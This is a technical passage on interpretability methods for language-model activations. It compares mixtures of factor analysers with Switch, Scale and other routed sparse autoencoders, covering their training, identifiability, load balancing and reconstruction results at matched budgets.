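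EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, and it has no learning rate to tune. Like k-means, though, it can stop at a mediocre solution that depends on where it started. An earlier algorithm by Hinton, Dayan and Revow used approximate EM for the regions, with gradient descent inside it to fit each factor model. The 1996 paper, which is a derivation with no experiments, replaced that inner loop with an exact solution.

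### Why the language-model version uses gradient descent

Thirty years later, Shafran and colleagues went back to gradient descent. They minimise the average of −log p(x) over a batch of activations, adjusting μ, W, Ψ and π together. They say they use this objective because it learns the clusters and the local directions in one optimisation. That is a good reason to prefer it to clustering first and running PCA afterwards, but it doesn't favour gradient descent over EM, which maximises the same likelihood. They do not compare the two methods.

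The better reason to use gradient descent instead of EM is probably practical. Gepperth points out that standard EM has to pass through the entire dataset before each update. For Llama-3.1-8B, 100 million activations take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and each EM round would have to read them all. Gradient descent updates the parameters after every batch. Some versions of EM also work on batches, but Gepperth objects that they add several settings that are hard to tune, which removes much of EM's appeal.

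EM for MFAs can also converge slowly. It often combines one EM loop for the clusters with another for the factors, and *A Hybrid Mixture Approach for Clustering and Characterizing Cancer Data* (2025) attributes slow convergence to this double iteration, especially when a dataset has fewer samples than variables. A set of language-model activations has far more samples than variables overall, but at K = 32,000 the average region has fewer samples than variables, so the problem may still arise.

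Richardson and Weiss (2018) had already modelled whole images with a mixture in *On GANs and GMMs*. According to Gepperth, they trained it by gradient descent, starting from k-means, because they had so many samples.

EM may still be feasible at this scale. *Sublinear Variational Optimization of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Salwig, Kahlke and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing every data point with every region, which takes up most of the computation. With N data points, K regions and r factors, one ordinary EM round for an MFA takes on the order of N × K × d × r operations. The paper's method keeps a short list of plausible regions for each data point and sets the point's responsibilities for all other regions to zero. In each round, it tries a limited number of new candidates, mainly regions similar to those already on the list, and keeps the best. Swapping one region for another raises the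 training objective exactly when the new region gives the point a higher joint probability than the old one, so these updates never lower the objective.

They fitted models with more than 10 billion parameters to about 100 million images in under nine hours on a single processor. Shafran and colleagues had as many data points, but these models had about seven times as many parameters as their largest atlas. The speed may not carry over from images to activations, because a short list of candidates helps only if similar regions are easy to find. Still, the list should suit activations rather well, since nearly all of the responsibility for an activation goes to one or two regions.

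### The training runs on Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, one for each combination of two models, two layers and three values of K (1,000, 8,000 and 32,000). Every region had rank 10. The models were Gemma-2-2B, at layers 6 and 18, and Llama-3.1-8B, at layers 8 and 22. In both models, these layers are about one third and two thirds of the way up. The researchers trained each MFA on 100 million residual-stream activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text.

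The initial centroids were the cluster means from the k-means run on 4 million activations. All regions started with equal weight, and the shared Ψ started as the identity matrix. Every entry of every loading was drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Random loadings were perhaps a reasonable choice at K = 32,000, where the k-means clusters were too small for local PCA. At K = 1,000, the clusters averaged 4,000 activations each, and starting from local PCA might have saved some training.

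(These 12 MFAs are not the ones behind every result in their paper. To test how well an MFA locates a concept, they fitted much smaller ones, with 25 to 250 regions and ranks from 10 to 50, to the benchmark's own training examples at every layer.)

They also tried initialising the centroids with randomly selected activations and, separately, with draws from a normal distribution independent of the data. All other settings stayed the same, and they considered training converged once the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between steps.

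| Initial centroids | Steps to convergence | Distance between learned centroids (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 143.76 ± 106.18 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.26 ± 65.41 |
| Random numbers | 38,880 | 71.92 ± 10.33 |

Random initialisation did worst, taking 39% more steps than k-means and often leading to a poor solution with a lower likelihood. Random points in a space of thousands of dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from one another. The distances between the learned centroids still had a small spread (10.33), so many of the centroids may never have moved to a cluster of their own.

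The difference between initialising with k-means and with randomly chosen activations is smaller. Random activations converged 7% sooner, and the step counts exclude the time k-means itself takes. Shafran and colleagues still prefer k-means because it reached a higher likelihood, and they interpret the very uneven distances between centroids after random initialisation as a sign of poorer coverage. The likelihood is stronger evidence than the distances, which are hard to interpret by themselves because real clusters need not be evenly spaced and a few centroids on outliers would raise both the mean and the spread. Random activations look like a reasonable fallback for datasets too large for k-means, and Shafran and colleagues suggest resampling any that start too close together.

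Gepperth got good results from random starting values by training only the centroids for the first 15 passes through the data, and then all the parameters together for another 50. If the centroids don't settle before the loadings and noise variances, training gets stuck early in a bad solution. The experiments used 25 regions with four factors each, on small images of digits and clothes, so the method may not work for 32,000 regions. Shafran and colleagues' result doesn't rule it out, though, because their random start had no centroid-only phase.

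This training does not determine K or the rank. Ghahramani and Hinton suggest comparing several settings on held-out data, or growing or pruning the mixture as it trains, which is quicker but may fit slightly worse. In *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, Ghahramani and Beal average over possible parameter values instead of choosing one set, and their procedure infers the number of regions and a separate number of factors for each. This would suit language-model activations, whose local dimension is uneven.

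### Why a single loading means little

The data determine a region's subspace but leave the individual loadings undetermined. Let Q be any rotation of the r factors, so that QQᵀ = I. Replacing W with WQ gives

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Multiplying the loadings on the right by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves the covariance unchanged, so the density of every activation, the responsibilities and the likelihood also stay the same. The factors z become Qᵀz, whose entries are still independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Gepperth uses the same fact to drop a rotation matrix from the loadings, since it doesn't affect the distribution of the model's samples.

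For example, suppose a region has the two loadings (2, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). The new loadings aren't perpendicular, but both pairs produce a variance of 4 along the first coordinate, a variance of 1 along the second, and no correlation, so they describe the same ellipse of points. If the first coordinate stood for formality and the second for tense, an analyst would report one feature for each when given the first pair, but two features that mix formality with tense when given the second. The analyst could not tell from any amount of data which report was right.

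With ten factors, the loadings in each region can be rotated through 45 independent angles. The trained loadings depend on the random start and the optimiser's path, and a second run could reach the same subspace with entirely different columns. Local PCA fixes the axes by convention, making them perpendicular and ordering them by variance. Taking the singular value decomposition of each Wₖ applies the same convention to an MFA and makes the axes reproducible, as long as no two have the same variance. This doesn't make the axes meaningful, because a network's concepts need not lie along the directions of greatest variance.

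Rotating the factors doesn't change the subspace, the shape of the Gaussian inside it, or the distances between activations in local coordinates. Shafran and colleagues use these distances in one of their tests, which assesses whether an activation's offset from its centroid is interpretable. They take the activation's ten nearest neighbours and ten farthest points in the region's local coordinates, then check whether the neighbours share a concept that the far points lack. The result therefore doesn't depend on which rotation of the loadings the optimiser found.

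Elsewhere they label loadings one at a time, using the 12 contexts with the highest coordinate and the 12 with the lowest. They also identified "League" and "Commission" as two directions of the "National" region by looking at single loadings. Such labels can describe a direction accurately without showing that it is one of the region's natural parts. It would be worth repeating the labelling after a random rotation of the loadings to see whether the labels get worse.

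### Later work on activations

Shafran and colleagues believe they were the first to apply MFAs to language models, so there is little follow-up work. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) trained MFAs on The Pile for four models: Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B. They fitted a separate MFA for each rank (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) and represented a concept, such as animals or countries, by the region most associated with it.

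On Gemma-3-1B, a single factor analyser scored higher than the MFA at steering the model towards these concepts. However, Appapogu and colleagues fitted the single analyser only to activations that precede words for the concept, while the MFA was fitted to general text without concept labels. We therefore learn more from this comparison about the value of labelled examples than about whether to use a mixture. The comparison also puts the MFA at a disadvantage by allowing it only one region per concept, even though neighbouring regions often share a theme.

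A different extension would let an activation use several regions at once. An MFA can split responsibility for an activation between two regions, but it then averages two competing explanations of the whole activation and can't add one region's local variation to the other's. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a model that can add variation from several regions. The model starts from ordinary local PCA on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 256 k-means clusters and 16 axes per cluster, fitted to 120,000 activations. It then reconstructs each test activation by combining up to 16 of these local subspaces.

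This captured 84.0% of the variance in 30,000 held-out activations, against 74.5% for global PCA with 256 axes. Each activation uses at most 16 subspaces of 16 axes, or 256 directions, so the two methods use roughly the same number per activation. But the local model has to store far more, since it selects its directions from a set of 4,096. Once an activation can draw on 16 regions, its region label also no longer identifies its location. The local subspaces are then entries in a dictionary, like the directions of an SAE, except that each entry has 16 dimensions instead of one.

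## Training sparse autoencoders behind a router

A routed SAE uses a router to choose among several small SAEs, called experts. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) built the simplest version, the Switch SAE, to make wide dictionaries more efficient to train, although the design also resembles an atlas with a sparse dictionary in each chart. The encoder is the bottleneck in a TopK SAE because it has to score every dictionary entry before discarding nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues had already written code that skips the unused entries in the other steps of training, but the encoder still has to score each one, and storing the scores takes up most of the memory. A router avoids scoring most entries because only the chosen expert's encoder runs. Some language models, such as Mixtral, use the same *mixture-of-experts*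 design in their own layers.

### One activation through a Switch SAE

A Switch SAE with N experts processes an activation x in four steps.

1. The router subtracts a learned offset from x and computes one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1: p(x) = softmax(W_router(x − b_router)).
2. The expert with the highest probability receives the activation. The others do nothing.
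3. The chosen expert works like a small TopK SAE. It takes x − b_pre, where b_pre is a second learned offset that all the experts share, keeps its k highest-scoring features, and adds up their directions to give an output v.
4. The reconstruction is x̂ = p·v + b_pre, where p is the router's probability for the chosen expert.

With three experts and router scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The router sends the activation to the first expert, and step 4 multiplies that expert's output by 0.67.

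The shrinking looks like a nuisance, but without it the router couldn't learn. A tiny change in the router's weights almost never changes which expert comes first, so the choice itself provides no gradient. Multiplying by p makes the error depend smoothly on the router. The derivative of the squared error with respect to p is

−2 v·(x − b_pre − p·v)

If p·v falls short of the target, training raises p, and if it overshoots, training lowers p.

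This is an indirect way to learn an assignment. Once p·v is the best multiple of v, the derivative is zero, even if another expert would have come much closer to x. The other experts did not run, so their reconstructions can't be compared. Local PCA compares the reconstructions from all the charts before it assigns a point, and an MFA computes a likelihood for every region. A Switch SAE skips that computation, so its assignments are weaker evidence of which local model fits best.

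Multiplying by the router's probability also makes feature strengths harder to interpret. A feature with a score of 10 contributes 9 units to the reconstruction if the router gave its expert a probability of 0.9, but only 5 units if the probability was 0.5. Analysts comparing strengths should therefore use the score times this probability.

Mudide and colleagues trained most of their Switch SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, where activations have 768 coordinates, using about 820 million tokens. They initialized both offsets to the geometric median of a batch of activations (a kind of average that outliers barely affect), and training then adjusted them separately.

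### Keeping every expert busy

An expert that receives no activations gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't improve. Left alone, a router may send nearly everything to a few experts that did well early in training. The Switch SAE therefore has a second loss term, which its designers took from mixture-of-experts language models:

L_aux = N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of a batch that goes to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. L_aux is 1 when all experts have equal shares and equal average probabilities, and N when the router sends the whole batch to one expert with probability 1. With four experts, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and average probabilities equal to those shares, L_aux is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08.

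The shares are computed from counts, which change in jumps, so the gradient passes only through the probabilities. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026), which applies the same loss to attention heads, gives the derivative with respect to Pᵢ as N × fᵢ. The loss therefore pushes down the busiest expert's probability hardest. In the example, it pushes seven times as hard on the busy expert as on each of the others.

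The total loss is

L = L_recon + α × d × L_aux

where L_recon is the squared reconstruction error and d is the number of coordinates. The factor d is there because the squared error also grows with the number of coordinates. Mudide and colleagues tried 11 values of α between 0.001 and 100, with 16 and with 32 experts, and α = 3 gave the lowest error in both cases. The error was not very sensitive to the choice. A different model may need a different value, because multiplying all the activations by ten multiplies L_recon by a hundred and leaves L_aux as it was.

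This term can keep the experts from matching real clusters. Suppose there are two experts and the activations fall into two clusters, containing 90% and 10% of them. Giving each cluster its own expert makes L_aux equal to 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64, against 1 for an even split. At α = 3, this adds 0.64 × 3 × d to the loss relative to an even split, or 1.92 per coordinate. Unless an even split raises the squared error by more than that, training favours dividing the large cluster between the experts and grouping the small cluster with one of the parts.

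The MFA loss that Shafran and colleagues use has no balancing term, so the mixture weights can settle at 0.9 and 0.1 without penalty. Since the Switch SAE's error hardly depended on α, the weight on its balancing term, a researcher interested in geometry could probably use a much smaller value. The sweep doesn't settle this, because it measured only reconstruction error and not how unevenly the router distributed inputs among the experts.

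### How much computation the router saves

One training step takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters in use for each activation and D is the number of activations in the batch. A TopK SAE with M features has an encoder and a decoder of M × d numbers each, so P = 2Md. A Switch SAE uses its router and one expert:

P = dN + 2Md/N

Mudide and colleagues drop the first term as negligible, which leaves 2Md/N, a reduction by a factor of N. This approximation is accurate for a small number of experts. The table shows the results of the full formula for their *width-matched* SAEs, which have 24,576 features in total regardless of the number of experts.

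| Experts | Features per expert | Parameters used per activation | Saving over a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TopK SAE) | 24,576 | 37.7 million | none |
| 16 | 1,536 | 2.37 million | 15.9 times |
| 32 | 768 | 1.20 million | 31.3 times |
| 64 | 384 | 0.64 million | 59 times |
| 128 | 192 | 0.39 million | 96 times |

With 128 experts, the router makes up only 0.3% of all parameters but a quarter of those in use, so the number in use falls by a factor of 96 instead of 128. P is smallest when N is √(2M), which is about 222 experts for this dictionary and gives a factor of about 111. Beyond that point, each additional expert adds more parameters to the router than it removes elsewhere.

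One can also use the saved computation to add features. In the *FLOP-matched* comparison (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), each expert is as wide as the original TopK SAE. Eight experts with 24,576 features each form a dictionary of 196,608 features, while the computation per activation stays nearly the same as for the original SAE. In this setup, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as a TopK SAE with about a tenth of the training computation.

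Reducing the number of operations does not always reduce training time. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained a different kind of routed SAE from Mudide and colleagues'. It scores one sixteenth as many features per token as the wide dictionary they compared it with, but it took 10 to 12% longer to train. They suspect the overhead comes from sorting activations by expert and multiplying many small matrices, but they have not profiled the code. Mudide and colleagues expect the largest gains on clusters of processors, where each expert can run on its own processor.

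### In what sense an expert is a chart

A chart has a region, a centre and its own axes, and an expert has at least a region. Expert i scores higher than expert j when (wᵢ − wⱼ)·(x − b_router) is positive, where wᵢ and wⱼ are their rows of the router matrix. Every boundary between two experts is therefore flat and passes through the point b_router. The regions are cones with their tips at that point, so two clusters in the same direction from it, one near and one far, always go to the same expert. In 768 dimensions this is a mild restriction, because training can move the point. However, no expert's region can surround another's, whereas in an MFA a broad Gaussian's region can surround a narrow one's.

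All the experts share b_pre, so none has a centre of its own. When the circle was cut into four arcs, with a centroid and a line for each, the error was about 0.0077. If four experts each cover one arc and may use one feature, with b_pre at the centre of the circle, every expert's line must pass through that centre. The best direction for the expert on the top arc is then straight up, and the error is 0.18, the same as for the global SAE with four entries and one active. The router divides the circle correctly but doesn't reduce the error, because a dictionary with a shared offset makes the same division by choosing its top feature.

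With two features per expert the error drops to zero, as it does for the global SAE. In general, an expert can reproduce the effect of a centroid by keeping one feature for the direction from b_pre to the middle of its region. This uses one of its k slots, a small share when k is 32. An analyst can look for such features by listing the ones that are active on almost every activation an expert receives. Giving each expert its own offset would also be easy. For 64 experts on GPT-2 small, this would add 49,152 parameters, about 0.13% of the number in the width-matched SAE.

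The analogy is weakest for the axes. A chart describes all its points with the same few coordinates, while an expert uses a different set of k features for each activation. In the FLOP-matched models, every expert has 24,576 features in a 768-dimensional space, so it is as rich as a global dictionary and does not visibly limit the shape of its region. The width-matched models with many experts are closer to an atlas. With 128 experts, each has 192 features, so its outputs all lie in an affine subspace of at most 192 dimensions through b_pre. Even so, Mudide and colleagues found that the decoder directions did not form clear groups by expert, although the encoder directions did.

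| | MFA | Switch SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | one learned centroid per region | one offset shared by all experts |
| Local directions | about ten, all in use | hundreds or thousands, k in use |
| Assignment | likelihood under every region | router score, one expert runs |
| Boundaries | curved in general | flat, through one common point |
| Share of the data | learned weights, free to differ | pushed towards equality |

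So "expert 12" is a much weaker description of an activation than "region 412" of an MFA. It means that the router, which is trained partly to use all sub-dictionaries equally, selected one of them. This gives little information about where in the cone the activation lies.

### Several experts at once

A single expert must reconstruct everything in an activation, including features that occur in every kind of text. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the duplication among Switch SAE experts to this. Their Scale SAE uses e ≥ 2 experts for each activation. One TopK selects from the features of all the active experts, so 30 of 32 slots may go to one expert and two to another. The reconstruction is the sum of the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its router probability. The balancing loss has the same form as before, but without the factor d.

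The TopK compares features before the formula applies the router's probabilities, so it could waste slots on features that contribute less to the reconstruction than the ones it rejects. For example, if two experts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the TopK ranks a feature with a score of 10 in the less likely expert above one with a score of 5 in the more likely expert. The first feature contributes 1 unit to the reconstruction, while the second would have contributed 3.

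The other new component is *feature scaling*, which changes each expert's encoder. The encoder has one row per feature, and the rows in an expert may come to resemble one another. Let W̄ be the average row and ΔW each row's deviation from it. The Scale SAE uses

Ŵ = W̄ + (1 + ω)ΔW

where ω is learned. For two rows (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the cosine similarity is 0.92. With ω = 1 they become (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), and the similarity falls to 0.72. In training, ω always settled at a positive value, and a larger one when more experts were active. Xu and colleagues describe this as amplifying high frequencies, by analogy with image filters, although the encoder rows have no frequencies in the usual sense.

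An encoder with feature scaling can represent only what an ordinary encoder can. For any ω above −1, an ordinary encoder could have the same rows as Ŵ, and after training one can store Ŵ and discard ω. The benefit of feature scaling must come from its effect on the path of training, since the gradient now moves the differences between rows faster than their average. With 16 active experts and few active features, training without feature scaling did badly, and feature scaling removed most of the problem.

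Xu and colleagues call the Scale SAE an intermediate architecture between a routed SAE and an ordinary dense one, and the formulas support this. With one active expert (e = 1), it is a Switch SAE apart from feature scaling. With all experts active, it is a TopK SAE whose feature strengths are multiplied by router probabilities. In between, the set of active experts stops identifying a location. Choosing two experts out of 64 gives 2,016 possible sets, but choosing eight out of 256, another setting they tried, gives about 400 trillion, too many to label as regions. For the word "apples", the eight active experts supplied features for plural nouns, for fruit and for the company Apple. These look like entries in a global dictionary, with the router serving as an index that makes it quicker to search.

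Adding a second expert gave most of the reduction in error, and further experts helped little. This fits the view that activations are sums of several things present at once. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) model an activation this way, as a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes. They built synthetic data by adding together points from circles, spheres, tori and single directions. MFAs in their published form broke up or collapsed the shapes, while models that select a few small blocks of directions and add them together recovered the shapes well.

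The MFA's failure is unsurprising, because it needs a separate region for every possible sum. If an activation combined five independent factors with ten clusters each, a mixture would need 100,000 regions to cover the combinations, while an additive model would need 50 clusters. But the synthetic data was built to fit the additive model, which Fel and colleagues present as a hypothesis about real activations.

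*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which uses a router to choose between layers. The router sums a token's activations from the middle half of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's layers, picks the layer with the highest probability, and passes that layer's activation, scaled by the probability, to a TopK SAE. Every layer shares the features of this single SAE, so despite its name, RouteSAE is a global dictionary extended over several layers rather than a mixture of local models. It differs from a Switch SAE, which divides the dictionary for one layer.

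### Experts designed around geometry or meaning

Other designs use experts to match parts expected in the data. *Mixture Model Auto-Encoders* (Lin, Song and Ba, 2021) does this for image clustering, with one sparse autoencoder per cluster. It assigns images to clusters by inference in a probability model, as an MFA does, so it needs no separate router.

Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, applied the idea to language models. They conjecture that a model's embeddings form a *stratified space*, a union of smooth pieces that may have different dimensions. To test this, they trained seven small dictionaries of 32 entries each on activations from the last layer. Each dictionary uses a fixed number of entries, from 8 in the simplest to 32 in the most complex. The gate compares a projection of the activation with one learned key per dictionary and blends the dictionaries'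 outputs using the resulting probabilities. If low-dimensional pieces exist, the gate should send their activations to the simpler dictionaries.

Li and Sarwate took 500 samples from each of six collections of reviews, tweets and news. They divided the embeddings into five strata and counted the PCA directions needed to capture 75% of the variance in each. The counts ranged from 5 to 15 in RoBERTa, from 2 to 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 3 to 12 in a small DeepSeek model. These differences are consistent with the uneven local dimensions that Domenichelli and colleagues measured.

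The gate gives much weaker support. In the DeepSeek model, a stratum of dimension 4 used dictionaries with 21.0 active entries on average, and the stratum of dimension 12 used slightly fewer, 20.4. In RoBERTa, all five averages lie between 19.5 and 20.7. A gate that weighted the seven dictionaries equally for every input would average exactly 20. The strata may well differ in dimension, but the experts don't seem to reflect this. The dictionaries also have no offsets, so Li and Sarwate's experts lack centres, even though their purpose was to model geometry.

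The hierarchical SAE of Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, comes closer to a chart. Its router is an ordinary TopK SAE whose features are meant to represent general concepts such as "dog". Each of these parent features has a small SAE attached, which works in its own low-dimensional subspace and runs only when the parent is active. It adds one more specific feature, such as "corgi". An active parent j thus contributes

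zⱼdⱼ + (one direction from subspace j)

The parent's direction dⱼ acts as a centroid, and the attached SAE describes the offset from it, much as in μₖ + Wₖzₖ. However, the parent's strength zⱼ varies, so the centroid moves along a line. Several parents are usually active together, so an activation is the sum of the outputs of several such local models.

The gate here has its own meaning, which a Switch router need not have. Muchane and colleagues encourage this by adding a small loss on the reconstruction from the parents alone, and they use no loss term to spread inputs evenly across the SAEs. The attached SAEs add little computation because each runs only when its parent is active. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a follow-up design in which each active parent can activate several specific features instead of one.

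Bistras and Johnson used the router already built into a mixture-of-experts language model instead of training their own. At the layer they studied in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, this router sends each token to eight of 128 experts. For each expert, they trained a bank of 512 features on only that expert's outputs, with at most four features active per token. Each token therefore has access to 4,096 of the 65,536 features and uses at most 32. The method needs no balancing loss, and the network certainly uses this division of tokens, whereas it may not use the divisions given by k-means clusters, MFA regions or Switch experts.

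They compared this design with three controls. The first kept the design but scrambled the link between experts and banks for every sequence, which lowered the explained variance from 52% to 39%. The other two chose a bank by the expert's rank in the router's ordering instead of its identity, and they reached 48% and 46%. These results indicate that the expert's identity carries real information. Some of this information follows from simple algebra. Each of the model's experts computes its output from 704 internal values, so the output lies in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions within the 2,816-dimensional space. The expert's identity therefore determines this subspace before any training. The banks thus have local directions in a stricter sense than Switch experts do, although, like Switch experts, they share a single mean.

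Bistras and Johnson tested one layer with ten million tokens, and they describe the outputs of the model's experts, whereas the other methods mostly describe the residual stream. They also have not compared the network's router with a learned one over the same 128 banks, so it is unclear whether the network's own division is better for a dictionary than a learned one or only easier to obtain.

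## Measuring reconstruction at a matched budget

Bigger models nearly always reconstruct better, so the error of a mixture of local models is hard to interpret without a dictionary of the same size for comparison. But "size" has at least five reasonable meanings here, and the same mixture can be large by one definition and small by another.

- *FLOPs* are the arithmetic operations per activation. A router saves most of them, while an MFA has to compare each activation with every region.
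- *Total features* are all the directions in the dictionary, whichever expert holds them.
- *Stored parameters* are the numbers kept in memory. An SAE stores two vectors per feature (one in the encoder, one in the decoder), and a rank-10 MFA stores eleven per region.
- *Active coefficients* are the numbers that describe one activation. For an SAE this is L0. For a rank-10 MFA it is ten, or eleven with the centroid.
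- *Bits* measure the whole message a reader would need to rebuild the activation, including which features or region to use.

### Switch SAEs at equal computation and equal width

Mudide and colleagues compared Switch and TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 8 to 128, and found that which one performed better depended on the budget.

| Held equal | Switch SAE | TopK SAE | Lower error |
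|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per activation | 8 experts, 196,608 features, 302 million parameters | 24,576 features, 38 million parameters | Switch |
| Total features | 16 experts, 24,576 features, a sixteenth of the FLOPs | 24,576 features | TopK |

At equal FLOPs, Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts all beat the TopK SAE on both squared error and loss recovered, and each increase in the number of experts helped. The tenfold reduction in training computation comes from separate runs with 32 active features and SAEs of many sizes. When the total number of features was equal, the TopK SAE consistently outperformed the Switch SAEs, which still mostly beat two older designs, the ReLU SAE and the Gated SAE.

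A Switch SAE therefore buys a lower error with memory. The eight-expert model in the first row stores eight times as many parameters as its rival. Someone short of processor time should prefer it, and someone short of memory should prefer the TopK SAE. The gap at equal width narrowed as the SAEs grew, and Mudide and colleagues suggest that it may become imperceptible at large scale, but that is an extrapolation. (Part of the gap comes from experts that learn the same features as one another.)

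They also trained width-matched pairs at other places in the network, with eight experts and 64 active features. Besides the residual stream, they tried the outputs that attention and MLP sublayers add to it. These are some of the results:

| Activations | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
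| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| GPT-2 layer 2, MLP output | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

Mudide and colleagues conclude that routing worsens reconstruction slightly on the residual stream and considerably elsewhere. For variance explained, this contrast arises partly from comparing absolute rather than relative changes. At layer 8, the unexplained share rises from 1.1% to 1.3% on the residual stream and from 21.8% to 26.7% on the MLP output. The relative increases are similar, at about 18% and 22%, and rounding alone could put the first anywhere from 9% to 29%.

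Loss recovered supports their conclusion better. The unrecovered share of the loss rises from 0.6% to 0.7% on the residual stream, from 13.2% to 19.9% on the MLP output, and from 6.2% to 15.2% on the attention output.

Squared error alone can be misleading. On the MLP output at layer 2, the Switch SAE explains 99.8% of the variance but recovers only 70% of the loss, presumably because a few directions hold nearly all the variance while later layers depend on other directions.

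Scores for loss recovered also depend on the baseline. Mudide and colleagues use an activation of zeros, while *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, uses the mean activation. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 ordinarily, 3.2 with reconstructions, 8 with the mean and 13 with zeros. The same reconstruction then scores 0.98 against zeros and 0.96 against the mean, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable. The mean is the more natural baseline for an atlas, since an atlas with one region and no axes would produce it.

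### A second FLOP-matched test with a different result

Xu and colleagues also matched FLOPs on layer 8 of GPT-2, and their Switch SAE did not beat the TopK SAE. Their models were much narrower than those in the FLOP-matched test by Mudide and colleagues, where every expert had 24,576 features. Xu and colleagues' TopK SAE had 768 features, as many as the activation has coordinates, and their Switch SAE had 32 experts of 768 features each.

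Width probably matters because every expert has to cover the features that occur in all kinds of text. If there are, say, 400 of these, they fill more than half of an expert with 768 slots, leaving it little room to specialise, but less than 2% of one with 24,576. Training may also have contributed, since Xu and colleagues report that their single-expert models were unstable.

The paper's own Scale SAE, which activates several experts at once, cut squared error on general web text by 37%, 42% and 43% relative to the next-best baseline, at L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. The gain was smaller at lower L0. The abstract reports a smaller improvement of 24% over earlier routed SAEs.

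These gains hold only at equal FLOPs. The Scale SAE had 24,576 features, 32 times as many as the TopK SAE, and a TopK SAE of the same width would be a much stronger baseline. The FLOPs are also not quite equal, because in the version with 256 experts, the router adds about 197,000 parameters to the 1.18 million in the active encoders and decoders, which increases computation by about one sixth.

The lower error also did not always lead to better predictions by the language model. On a set of biomedical exam questions, the Scale SAE had the lowest squared error in nearly every setting, but its loss recovered was close to the TopK SAE's, slightly lower at an L0 of 4 or less and higher at 8 or more.

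### MFAs against public SAEs

Shafran and colleagues measured how well their 12 MFAs reconstruct 10 million activations from Wikipedia. They compared the MFAs with SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and with k-means, which replaces each activation with its nearest centroid. The numbers are mean squared errors per coordinate. They are not divided by the variance of the activations, so they can be compared only within a row.

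| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1K regions | k-means, 1K | MFA, 8K regions | k-means, 8K | MFA, 32K regions | k-means, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 1.530 | 0.896 | 1.265 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 7.629 | 4.678 | 6.622 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
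| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

In the paper's table, the MFA has lower error than the SAEs in four of the twelve comparisons: at Llama layer 8 for every number of regions, and at Gemma layer 18 with 32,000 regions. This contradicts the paper's text, which reports lower error for the SAEs in all settings.

On Llama, an MFA with 1,000 regions has less than a quarter of the SAE's error, but plain k-means with 1,000 centroids also beats the SAE easily, so the MFA's low error isn't much of an achievement. The centroids have 4 million parameters in total, while Llama Scope's SAEs have 268 million or 1.07 billion, depending on whether they have 32,768 or 131,072 features. An SAE of either size is unlikely to describe activations worse than 1,000 fixed points do if it is working properly.

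A more likely explanation is a mismatch in the test, for example between the activation scale the SAE was built for and the scale it received. Outlier tokens could also dominate the average error if the SAE reconstructs them poorly and a centroid happens to lie on them. Dividing the errors by the variance and leaving out the first token of each text would help settle the cause. Without these checks, this row is weak evidence for MFAs.

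The Gemma SAE has 65,536 features, and Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so the sizes are easy to work out:

| Model for Gemma-2-2B | Stored parameters | Error at layer 6, relative to the SAE | Error at layer 18, relative to the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 302 million | 1 | 1 |
| MFA, 1K regions | 25 million | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| MFA, 8K regions | 203 million | 1.51 | 1.02 |
| MFA, 32K regions | 811 million | 1.35 | 0.97 |

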